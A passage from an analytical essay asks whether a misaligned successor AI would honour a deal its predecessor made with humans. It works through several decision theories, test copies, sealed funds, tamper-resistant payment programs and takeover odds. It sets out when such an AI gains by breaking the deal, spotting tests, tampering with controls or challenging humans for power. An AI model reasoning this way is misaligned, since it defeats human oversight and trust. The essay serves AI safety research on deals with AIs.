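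Another reply is that humans don't need to read CoCo-R's mind if they can work out what FDT recommends. Suppose they conclude that clever agents break deals whenever nobody can punish them, and so refuse to deal. Clever agents would then lose by breaking deals, so a clever agent would keep them. This kind of argument is one reason people believe FDT makes AIs cooperative. It works only if the humans get the theory's answer right and base their decision on it, rather than refusing whatever the answer is or accepting because a rival is close behind. The humans would also need to know that CoCo-R follows the theory.

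A more exotic reply doesn't rely on the original humans as predictors. In some possible outcomes humanity keeps control and later builds trustworthy superintelligence, which could work out which AIs would have spared humans and reward those AIs with resources for their goals. Even if takeover is 85% likely, the argument goes, perhaps one in a thousand civilisations in our position would survive, and these could give up enough resources to secure a tiny share for all the rest. Critics respond that the failures may be correlated, since nearly every civilisation in our position would fail if making AI safe is far harder than we are equipped for. The survivors would also have to guess which of many possible AIs took over elsewhere, and what it wants. Even if the scheme works, CoCo-R would be sparing humans in exchange for resources from the survivors, and CoCo-Q's deal would play no part.

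*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* defends deals more practically, by recommending that they prioritize things humans can verify almost immediately, such as evidence that a model is misaligned. It also notes that early AIs may not be motivated to trade with "all of future humanity", because future humanity doesn't exist yet and can't negotiate. CoCo-R likewise doesn't exist yet in 2028 and can't negotiate, but deals that finish before it arrives avoid this problem because they don't depend on it.

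### Whose ignorance counts

Suppose the humans' offer did depend on CoCo-R's function. Under UDT, CoCo-R should then choose according to its prior, but unlike the hitchhiker, CoCo-R did not exist while the offer was open. When training begins, its weights are random and it has no beliefs. By the time it has beliefs detailed enough to represent the deal, it has probably also read that the deal took place and that AI systems own property.

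Let *g* be the probability, according to whichever prior CoCo-R uses, that AI systems have the benefit no matter what its function outputs. With a payment of 3 and forecasts that are right 90% of the time:

value of keeping = (1 − *g*) × 6.3 + *g* × 7

value of breaking = (1 − *g*) × 1 + *g* × 10

Keeping the deal is better if *g* is below about 64%, or below about 9% if the payment is 8. CoCo-Q could easily have had a low *g* before the offer in 2028, but CoCo-R's earliest beliefs might put *g* close to 100%. Under the same theory, CoCo-R should then keep the deal if it starts from CoCo-Q's prior and break it if it starts from its own.

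UDT doesn't specify which prior CoCo-R should use. Using CoCo-Q's would suit the humans, but CoCo-R has no evident reason to evaluate its options with an older model's beliefs, particularly if that model had different goals. People drawn to UDT have a similar difficulty choosing a prior for themselves. Someone could use her beliefs from the year she first heard the argument, her first coherent set of beliefs, or those of an imagined state in which she didn't know what she valued. These starting points can lead to different choices.

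One hope is that a fully worked-out UDT would have an agent choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was. CoCo-R would then choose partly on behalf of humans and CoCo-Q, since it might have turned out to be any of them. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues against this kind of universal agreement. In his example, you learn that there was a 50% chance that you would never have existed and that somebody with radically different values would have existed in your place. Before either of you existed, a deal to serve both sets of values might have been good for both. But from the first moment you exist, agreeing to it can't benefit you, because you are no longer at risk of never existing.

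Armstrong allows two exceptions, where agreeing might still benefit you after you exist. You might agree if somebody had simulated you before you existed and you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation, or if a large network of agents enforced the agreement.

Someone who judges policies by the prior, as Demski does, will say that Armstrong is asking the wrong question, because a policy shouldn't be judged by what would be profitable now. That may be a fair answer about rationality, but Armstrong's point still matters for predicting what a successor will do. An agent that doesn't already accept such an agreement sees no gain in starting to, so if training didn't give CoCo-R the older prior, nothing pushes CoCo-R to adopt it.

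### "Before" in arithmetic

Priors are even harder to specify when the uncertainty is about mathematics. The earlier coin toss, in which a predictor pays winners only if they would have paid after losing, is a version of a standard problem called counterfactual mugging. People who would pay after losing gain on average, but someone who has already lost the toss only loses money by paying.

Armstrong's version replaces the coin with a calculation: whether 17 × 19 is 323. An agent may not know the answer for a second or two, and in that time it could commit to paying as though either answer were possible. Armstrong thinks it should obviously just do the multiplication. But an agent that follows UDT and wants the benefits of ignorance has a motive not to, and there is no natural limit to the calculations it might want to avoid.

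A coin toss has a time before its outcome is settled, but 17 × 19 was always 323. For a fact like that, "before I knew" refers only to the state of some reasoner, and reasoners learn such facts in different orders and at different speeds. CoCo-R could probably work out from CoCo-Q's code and the company's records what CoCo-Q did and how the humans responded. To treat the offer as still open, it would have to ignore the result of that calculation. But it also needs a great deal of calculation to estimate how the humans would have responded to a breaker. It would therefore have to ignore enough that it doesn't already know the benefit arrived, while keeping enough to work out what its options are worth. UDT supplies no rule for choosing how much to ignore.

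CoCo-R can't wait until it has learned everything to decide which facts to use, because its decision would then depend on what it had learned. It could easily find a reason to use the fact it was supposed to set aside.

Setting facts aside also has a drawback, because learning usually helps an agent pursue its goals. An agent that fixes its policy early relies on its early beliefs being good enough. CoCo-R would be deciding what to do with a large share of the future using a picture of the world that it has long outgrown. There are many intermediate positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing, in which an agent ignores some kinds of information and uses others, and different successors might reasonably settle on different ones. It is also unclear which position training would favour, since agents that rely entirely on an early prior can lose badly when it is wrong, and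 agents that always respond to the latest facts are easy for others to exploit.

Reasoning from before the offer doesn't guarantee the outcome humans want either, because CoCo-R can then also reconsider how much to pay. In the example, a policy of paying the agreed 3 is worth 6.3. If desperate humans would have settled for 1, a policy of paying only 1 is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. The humans might have anticipated this and resolved never to accept less than 3.

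The situation then resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Whoever commits first to driving straight has an advantage over an opponent who watches and responds. So each side has a reason to commit early, before thinking much about the other. If both do, they crash, which for CoCo-R and the humans means no deal. Agents that update can still swerve when they see that the other side has committed.

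### Whether the theory is about commitments at all

Some of FDT's defenders think that explaining the theory in terms of earlier ignorance misdescribes it. On their view, the hitchhiker pays at the cash machine because, when she imagines not paying, she imagines dying in the desert. She didn't need to promise anything, and she doesn't have to pretend not to know where she is. If her way of imagining what would happen is correct, it gives the same answer whenever she uses it.

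They are therefore suspicious of bargains that look good only to an agent that hasn't thought about them. They describe the mugger with the mathematical coin as offering to pay an agent to decide without using a certain fact. The agent should accept if the payment is worth more than the use of that fact, as it may well be for a distant digit of pi. But when the fact is tied to the agent's basic ability to reason, the deal holds only until the agent thinks it through.

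Their opponents reply that people often gain by agreeing before they know more. Suppose every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. At age ten, most would gladly sign away a millionth of that galaxy in return for excellent health insurance if they turn out poor. Those who wait until they own the galaxy have no selfish reason to sign. The opponents grant that "commitment" simplifies FDT and UDT, but use the term because it is easier to follow.

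The defenders seem right about what the FDT formula says. On their reading, CoCo-R also doesn't have to choose between priors. It only has to suppose that its function outputs "break" and see whether the humans still grant the benefit. But premise 5 then becomes part of premise 3, and the argument depends on a logical counterfactual that nobody knows how to evaluate. Neither reading gives humans much assurance that CoCo-R will keep the deal. If it reads the theory as being about commitments, it can break the deal because its prior is too late, and if it accepts the defenders' reading, it can break the deal because it supposes the humans would grant the benefit anyway.

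### A successor that redesigns itself

CoCo-R might start out following CDT and then rewrite its own code. Demski points out that followers of CDT would often switch to FDT for later problems, which gives some reason to expect advanced AIs to end up with something like FDT.

Armstrong points out that a CDT agent that rewrites itself will take one box in a Newcomb problem if the predictor makes her prediction after learning of the rewrite, but will still take both boxes if she made it earlier.

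Suppose CoCo-R rewrites itself on 1 January 2030. For deals still to come, the humans can take its new design into account, so being a keeper is worth 6.3 and being a breaker is worth 1. For a deal whose benefit has already arrived, keeping is worth 7 and breaking is worth 10. By CDT's standard, the best design keeps every deal in which the other side made its forecast after that date and breaks the earlier ones, including CoCo-Q's deal from 2028.

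Complete followers of FDT also collect the million in older Newcomb problems, but an agent wouldn't do better by turning itself into one, because the rewrite doesn't change predictions already made. When the agent rewrites itself, the money is already in the box or it isn't, and a version that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more in either case. Similarly, in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a follower of CDT that rewrites itself ends up with a rule that still gives in to some blackmail.

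The cut-off date does less harm if CoCo-R can't tell whether a forecast falls before or after it. If CoCo-R would otherwise have an even chance of the benefit, it should design itself to pay 3 when the chance that the forecast is still to come is more than about 22%. But it would almost certainly know the date of a famous agreement. Holding back part of the benefit would help here too, because a new forecast after the rewrite would make that part a new deal.

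Armstrong also considers an agent that accepts FDT's wider notion of dependence but still chooses as CDT does, taking what it has seen as settled. This agent would immediately change itself to take one box in all Newcomb problems, old and new. But if it first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed against it, it has nothing to gain by becoming an agent that pays. CoCo-R is in roughly the same position when it first learns about the deal and finds that the benefit has already arrived.

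### What the benefit is worth to the successor

Every calculation so far has assumed that CoCo-R values the benefit at 10. Let *s* be the fraction of that value which the benefit has by CoCo-R's own standards:

value of keeping = *p* × (*s* × B − C)

value of breaking = (1 − *p*) × *s* × B

If the benefit is a fund for CoCo-Q's private projects and CoCo-R doesn't care about them, *s* is zero. With *p* = 0.9 and a payment of 3, keeping the deal is then worth −2.7 and breaking it is worth 0. CoCo-R therefore breaks the deal even if it reasons from the most favourable prior and accepts that the offer depended on its choice. The table shows how much of the benefit CoCo-R has to value for keeping the deal to be the better choice.

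| Cost of performing (B = 10, *p* = 0.9) | Fraction of the benefit the successor must value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.90 |
| 9 | even the whole benefit is not enough |

There are reasons to expect a low *s*. Redwood Research suggests that developers could deliberately change major parts of training, such as the data, between models so that misaligned generations are less likely to share goals. This would make it harder for CoCo-Q and CoCo-R to work together against humans, but it would also make CoCo-R less likely to want what CoCo-Q bargained for, and the two models less likely to reason alike. *A taxonomy of barriers* similarly explains the basic appeal of early deals by noting that neither humans nor the early AI can be confident that later AIs will share their values. So the difference in goals that makes CoCo-Q willing to help the humans also gives CoCo-R less reason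 to pay them.

The goals might be closer than this suggests. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal notes that an AI can be unsure of its own values and still expect other misaligned AIs to reach similar ones after enough thought. Humans could also choose a benefit useful for almost any goal, such as the property right in the main example, or money and computing power that an AI may use as it likes.

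But even a benefit of this kind is worth only what it adds to what CoCo-R would otherwise have had. A successor strong enough to take whatever it wants gains little from a legal right to own things, so *s* falls as the successor's power grows. It stays high only if the benefit helped make CoCo-R powerful, for instance because humans gave AI systems control of data centres that those systems couldn't have seized. *A taxonomy of barriers* warns that payments an AI can spend freely and that bring it lasting influence are also the most likely to help it attempt a takeover.

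## Reasons to keep a deal that need no logical counterfactuals

A successor that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates breaking the deal by what it would expect to find if it learned that it was going to break it. It never has to suppose that a fixed function gave a different output. If the humans' forecasts are usually right, breaking the deal is evidence that their forecast was unfavourable. This holds whether or not CoCo-R and CoCo-Q run the same function, and whether the humans modelled CoCo-R's reasoning or just looked at its developer's record.

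But CoCo-R already knows that AI systems own property, so keeping the deal can't give it further evidence that the benefit arrived. EDT avoids the impossible suppositions, but agents that follow it still break the deal once they have the benefit.

### News the successor hasn't had yet

Humans could hold some of the news back. Suppose they hand over half of the benefit, worth 5, and put the other half in a sealed fund only if they forecast that the successor will keep the deal. Nothing CoCo-R does later changes what is in the fund. With forecasts that are right 90% of the time:

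value of keeping = 5 + 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 6.5

value of breaking = 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5

A follower of EDT now keeps the deal whenever the sealed part is worth more than 3/0.8, or 3.75. CoCo-R may be strong enough to open the fund early, but it can foresee that it would then break the deal too. Opening the fund would therefore also be bad news about its contents.

A follower of CDT would break the deal here, because the fund is already full or empty. This is a strange arrangement for humans to choose, because if they can keep a fund out of a successor's reach, they can also wait until the successor pays before releasing it. Both theories would then recommend paying.

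EDT also gives a weaker reason to keep the deal to an agent that knows its own mind. Defenders of EDT often reply to the smoking lesion problem that the lesion must work by producing a desire to smoke. Someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. This reply, known as the tickle defence, allows EDT to recommend smoking, but it would also help CoCo-R justify breaking the deal. If the humans based their forecast on CoCo-R's goals, and it can inspect those goals, its choice may give it no further evidence about the forecast.

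Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, discusses a case where an agent cares too much about news. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is clean and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. A follower of EDT who gets the letter pays, because paying means that the house is clean, even though it has no effect on whether there are termites. A CoCo-R that reasons like this might pay humans, but it would also pay anyone else who chose cleverly which letters to send.

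### Correlated successors in a large universe

Whatever CoCo-R has seen on Earth, it can still be uncertain about what similar AIs do elsewhere. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilisations that nobody here can ever reach, and some of them may have made deals with AIs that are now stronger than they are. CoCo-R keeping its deal is evidence that successors that reason the same way keep theirs. Supporters call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. It could give a follower of EDT a reason to keep a deal even after receiving the benefit.

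CoCo-R gains only from distant deals in which the weaker party shares its goals. Suppose each successor loses 3 by keeping a deal, and the weaker party, which has much less to begin with, gains 30. The successor will share CoCo-R's goals in some of these deals, and the weaker party will share them in others. If the weaker party shares them more than a tenth as often as the successor does, CoCo-R's goals gain more than they lose when everyone keeps their deals. CoCo-R's own loss hardly affects this total, because its choice is evidence about so many others.

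It's hard to say whether CoCo-R's goals would be that common among weaker parties. If they are an accident of training, evolved species will rarely share them, though other early AIs might. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal similarly argues that humans have a reason to treat early AIs well here, because in some universes agents with other values may have power over early AIs that share our values.

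Redwood Research suggests that an early schemer might cooperate in this way with other early schemers in the same situation, if it accepts some controversial philosophy. Redwood considers cooperation with mature alien civilisations much less promising for such a model, because their situation is so different. This objection is weaker for CoCo-R, which is closer to those civilisations in capability. But if distant civilisations already know what CoCo-R will do, its choice can't be evidence for them, and CoCo-R may have little reason to expect anything in return.

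Even a CoCo-R that accepts all of this might not give the humans who made the deal what CoCo-Q promised them. Supporters suggest that the natural way to cooperate is to promote the combined values of everyone who cooperates. Humans would then be one party among very many, and their share needn't match the promise. The argument supports keeping the deal only if distant successors also regard keeping inherited deals as cooperative.

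CoCo-R could have reason to keep the deal even if it thinks EDT is probably wrong. Suppose it gives EDT a 10% chance of being correct, and that keeping the deal gains 50 by EDT's standard, which counts all the distant choices, and loses 3 by CDT's. The expected gain is then 5 and the expected loss is 2.7. Some philosophers argue on these grounds that an agent unsure between the two theories should usually act as EDT recommends. Comparing the two figures assumes that a unit of value under one theory equals a unit under the other, which is hard to justify. If the universe is infinite, the totals may be infinite too, and nobody has a fully satisfactory way to compare them.

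### Choosing a policy by its physical effects

Barnett wants to rely only on physical causes, as CDT does, and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. In policy-based CDT, the agent doesn't set its act in the causal graph. It sets its policy, meaning the kind of agent it is in the problem at hand:

value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(policy = "choose *a* in this problem")) × U(*o*)

The predictor in Newcomb's problem studied the agent's policy, so the policy had an ordinary physical influence on the prediction and on what is in the box. The agent also ignores anything it has observed since its policy came into being, so it pays the driver in the hitchhiker's problem.

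For Barnett, an agent's policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements its decision procedure, which could be a source file or pseudocode on a napkin. Suppose a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. The writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, so they should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If the professor instead asks the students to use whatever decision theory they like best, and they happen to build the same algorithm, the agents have separate policies and no reason to cooperate.

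CoCo-Q and CoCo-R look more like the second pair. A training plan doesn't determine how the finished model will decide, so CoCo-R's policy didn't exist until its weights did, after the offer. Its policy can't have influenced a benefit that arrived earlier, so policy-based CDT recommends breaking the deal.

CoCo-R's policy doesn't affect what CoCo-Q did either. Barnett illustrates this with a person who values a gym membership at $550 and can buy it for $600. She gets a $100 discount if she registered her interest last year, but she can't remember whether she did. The best plan would have been to register and then join. But joining now makes sense only if she thinks it at least 50% likely that she registered, because her present policy doesn't affect whether she did.

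Policy-based CDT could still support a deal if, before making the offer, the humans wrote down how the successor would treat inherited deals. The document would have to be exact, and training would have to follow it so reliably that the document counted as the first version of CoCo-R's decision procedure. A forecast based on it would then be a physical effect of CoCo-R's policy. Current training methods are far less reliable than this. Barnett also assumes that an agent's goals stay constant, and admits that the line between a policy and the things that merely influence it "appears worryingly arbitrary". A detailed training plan is close to that line.

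### A successor that might be the forecast

As explained earlier, even a follower of ordinary CDT may keep the deal if it might be the copy that humans are running to make their forecast. If *t* is CoCo-R's credence that it is the tested copy, and the deployed successor acts as the tested copy does, the general formula is:

gain from keeping = *t* × (B − C) − (1 − *t*) × C = *t* × B − C

Keeping the deal is better when *t* is above C/B, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.3 for a payment of 3. One test for every real occasion is enough if the payment is less than half the benefit. For a payment of 8, humans would have to run at least five tests for each real occasion and withhold the benefit if CoCo-R broke the deal in any of them.

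The tested copy stops running when the test ends, and all the benefit goes to the deployed copy. The formula therefore holds only if the two copies want the same things for the world. If each wants resources for itself, the tested copy gains nothing by keeping the deal and the deployed copy loses 3, so CoCo-R breaks the deal however high *t* is. A copy that gives the other's gains half the weight of its own would keep the deal at a payment of 3 only if *t* were above 0.46.

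CoCo-R can't rule out being in a test on the grounds that AI systems received the benefit in 2028, since the humans may have made up that history. But people who want to make deals with AIs have good reason not to deceive them. Redwood Research says that trying to teach AIs false facts could harm humans' credibility. It suggests a norm that labs never lie to an AI when the prompt contains special markers that only the labs can produce. If CoCo-R saw such a marker beside an account of the deal, it would know that it wasn't in a test, and *t* would be zero. Without the marker, it would have less reason to believe that there was a deal at all. If humans rely on both honest offers and deceptive tests, each will make the other less effective.

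### Judging the disposition and the act separately

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes applying CDT to dispositions and rules as well as acts. The right disposition is the one whose effects are best in expectation, and it can lead to wrong acts. For example, defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is better to be a cooperative person. Being cooperative could be better if the person will face many such dilemmas, if past cooperation brings new opportunities, or if others can tell what she is like. He thinks the resulting act of cooperation is irrational but the disposition behind it is rational.

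On this view, CoCo-R does wrong by keeping the deal, but it might be right for it to be the sort of AI that keeps deals. As with a successor that rewrites its own code, a disposition to keep only future deals seems even better, because CoCo-R would not have to keep the old one. That advantage would disappear if humans or other AIs judged CoCo-R by how it treats the promise it inherited. With the earlier figures, a keeper expects 6.3 from a new deal and a breaker expects 1. If a single new offer depends on its record, keeping the old deal gains it 5.3, which is more than the 3 CoCo-R would save by breaking the deal.

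However, the theory gives CoCo-R no reason to act on its disposition when the payment is due. MacAskill compares this disposition to that of people who keep promises and stand up for their friends without working out the consequences each time, and who do more good as a result. This works for people because habits are hard to set aside. An AI that checks every act against CDT would notice that making the payment is wrong by that standard.

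MacAskill briefly mentions a different view, on which an act is right when it follows the rules that would have the best results if all agents followed them. "Keep the deals you inherit" might well be one of those rules, in which case keeping the deal would be right. He finds this view less promising. It also seems unlikely to appeal to a misaligned AI, which has no evident reason to care what would happen if everyone followed a rule.

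Under the July 2026 proposal to treat FDT as loyalty to past commitments, an agent resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. The agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, and it can still evaluate policies the way EDT does. This is like deciding at night to get up early and then getting up because of that decision. Whether an agent can keep such a resolution when the stakes are very high depends on its psychology.

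The proposal works best for people because, when they make a commitment, hardly anyone has predicted their behaviour closely enough for it to matter. AI developers, by contrast, study their models closely before the models can commit to anything. CoCo-R also has no past self from 2028 to be loyal to, so it would have to be loyal to CoCo-Q. A company could encourage this by giving every generation the same name and training each one on a shared history. But a successor that thinks of CoCo-Q as its own earlier self might feel just as loyal to CoCo-Q's plans for taking over the company.

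### A successor that minds breaking a promise

Schwarz would keep CDT as it is and change what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose one of them cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so she stays silent without considering whether their choices are correlated. Similarly, a person proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone.

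The same change would work for CoCo-R. If humans gain 30 from a payment that costs CoCo-R 3, it will pay as long as it gives their gain more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Or it might dislike breaking promises enough that breaking this one would be worse for it than losing 3. Neither motive requires the humans to forecast accurately, or CoCo-R to share a function with anything or reason from a point before the offer. Of the reasons to keep a deal considered so far, these are the least affected by the benefit having already arrived.

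A dislike of breaking its own promises wouldn't give CoCo-R a reason to keep a promise that CoCo-Q made. People treat a human institution, rather than its current leaders, as the party that promised, which is why a new government normally pays its predecessor's debts. CoCo-R would need a similar attitude towards promises made by earlier models. A successor that cares about humans would have a reason to treat them well without any promise, but it might also replace the agreed terms with whatever it thinks is best for them.

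Training could produce an AI that is partly a maximiser and partly a creature of habit. In a simple model of such an AI, the odds of keeping a deal depend on two things:

log odds of keeping = *n* + *b* × (payoff from keeping − payoff from breaking)

Here *n* is how strongly the AI's training favours keeping promises, and *b* is how hard the AI pursues its own payoff. Once the AI has received the benefit, keeping the deal lowers its payoff by 3. If *n* is 4 and *b* is 1, the log odds are 1 and the AI keeps the deal about 73% of the time. If *b* rises to 2 and *n* stays the same, the log odds fall to −2 and the AI keeps the deal about 12% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why good behaviour in today's models may not last. A successor that pursues its goals twice as hard will behave as well only if its training favours keeping promises much more strongly.

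Nobody has measured *n* for inherited promises. It may come partly from the human writing in the training data, in which people usually keep their word, and partly from principles developers train into the model. Researchers could offer a model deals with different payoffs and see how quickly it stops keeping them as the temptation grows. To learn about successors, they would also have to compare how reliably the model keeps its own promises with how reliably it keeps those an older version made.

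One difficulty is that humans want deals precisely because training may have failed. A company that can't give its models the right goals may not be able to give them a sense of honour either. This problem seems serious but not fatal, because a model with strange goals could still have picked up a general reluctance to cheat, just as people with very different aims can share a dislike of lying. The company can also train CoCo-R in this way directly, without relying on anything that CoCo-Q did.

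### Programs that read each other

FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by Barasz and co-authors. One might expect two FairBots to wait for each other forever, but they cooperate:

1. Suppose that there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program finds the proof, so each cooperates.
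3. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is therefore provable, and both cooperate.

This is the theorem that led another agent to take $5 instead of $10. It does no harm here because FairBot only looks for a proof of what its opponent will do, and doesn't consider what would happen if it acted differently itself. Andrew Critch later showed that FairBots with a limit on the length of their proofs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Caspar Oesterheld designed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates unconditionally in a small fraction of cases, and in the rest it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The unconditional cases stop two such programs from simulating each other forever.

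Deals between generations don't fit this pattern, because CoCo-R has no code to read in 2028. Being able to read the code later wouldn't be enough either, because nobody knows how to prove much about what a network with billions of weights will do.

Humans could avoid both problems by making the payment depend on something much simpler than CoCo-R. They might write a short program that controls some of the data centres the successor will run on and transfers a fixed share of their output to humans from an agreed date. CoCo-Q and outside auditors could read the program before anyone agreed to the deal, and CoCo-R's decision theory wouldn't matter as long as it left the program running. Written instructions in the successor's training are easier to change. They are also less binding, because an auditor can learn from them what the company wanted the model to do, but not what it will do.

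CoCo-R will leave the program alone only if it would lose more by tampering than by paying. Suppose the payment is 3 and tampering has a 40% chance of losing CoCo-R the whole benefit of 10. Tampering would then lose it 4 on average, so it pays. As CoCo-R becomes better at hiding what it does, that chance falls, and at 30% the average loss from tampering is no greater than the payment. Larger payments make tampering more tempting, so this approach also suits small ones better.

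### What a successor still stands to lose

People mostly keep deals because they want to make more of them. Suppose that after every deal CoCo-R keeps, there is a chance *r* that humans will offer another one like it, and that they never deal again with a successor that cheats them:

value of always keeping = (B − C) / (1 − *r*)

value of breaking now = B

Keeping the deal is better when *r* is above C/B, the same threshold as for a successor that might be in a test. For a payment of 3, a 30% chance of another deal is enough. But *r* is high only while humans have something CoCo-R wants and can withhold it. CoCo-R may well expect humans to lose that ability. It would then break whichever deal it thought was the last, like the model that defected in the tenth round of its game.

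CoCo-R will presumably have a successor, which, like humans, could refuse to deal with it. CoCo-R may want that successor to honour the deals it makes. If later models honour the deals of models that honoured their own predecessors' deals, CoCo-R has a causal reason to pay what CoCo-Q owed. This incentive could sustain a long chain of deals even if no two models share a function. It fails if CoCo-R expects to be the last in the chain, either because it has become strong enough to prevent anyone from replacing it or because it can choose exactly what its successor will want.

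A stake in the existing order can also give a successor reason to keep a deal while it is unsure of winning a fight. Suppose that CoCo-R can break the deal only by challenging the humans, and that it gets 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Keeping the deal gives it 7, so it should challenge them only if its chance of success is above 70%. If each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the last, handing over half of them might lower its payoff only from 10 to 9, and it would need a chance above 90%. Redwood Research similarly argues that humans may still be able to make deals with such AIs when the AIs have a substantial chance of taking over. An AI that values the last galaxy as highly as the first is much harder to satisfy.

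Redwood Research uses the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. One reason he gives is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Humans and CoCo-R would have a severe form of this problem if power passed from one to the other while a payment was still owed. Redwood Research recommends paying AIs immediately when they can immediately show that a deal has improved their behaviour, which also builds a record of humans keeping their word. Humans could ask for prompt payment in return. If CoCo-Q and its successors paid in small instalments, each before humans released the next part of the benefit, CoCo-R would inherit only the latest instalment and would lose the next part of the benefit if it didn't pay.
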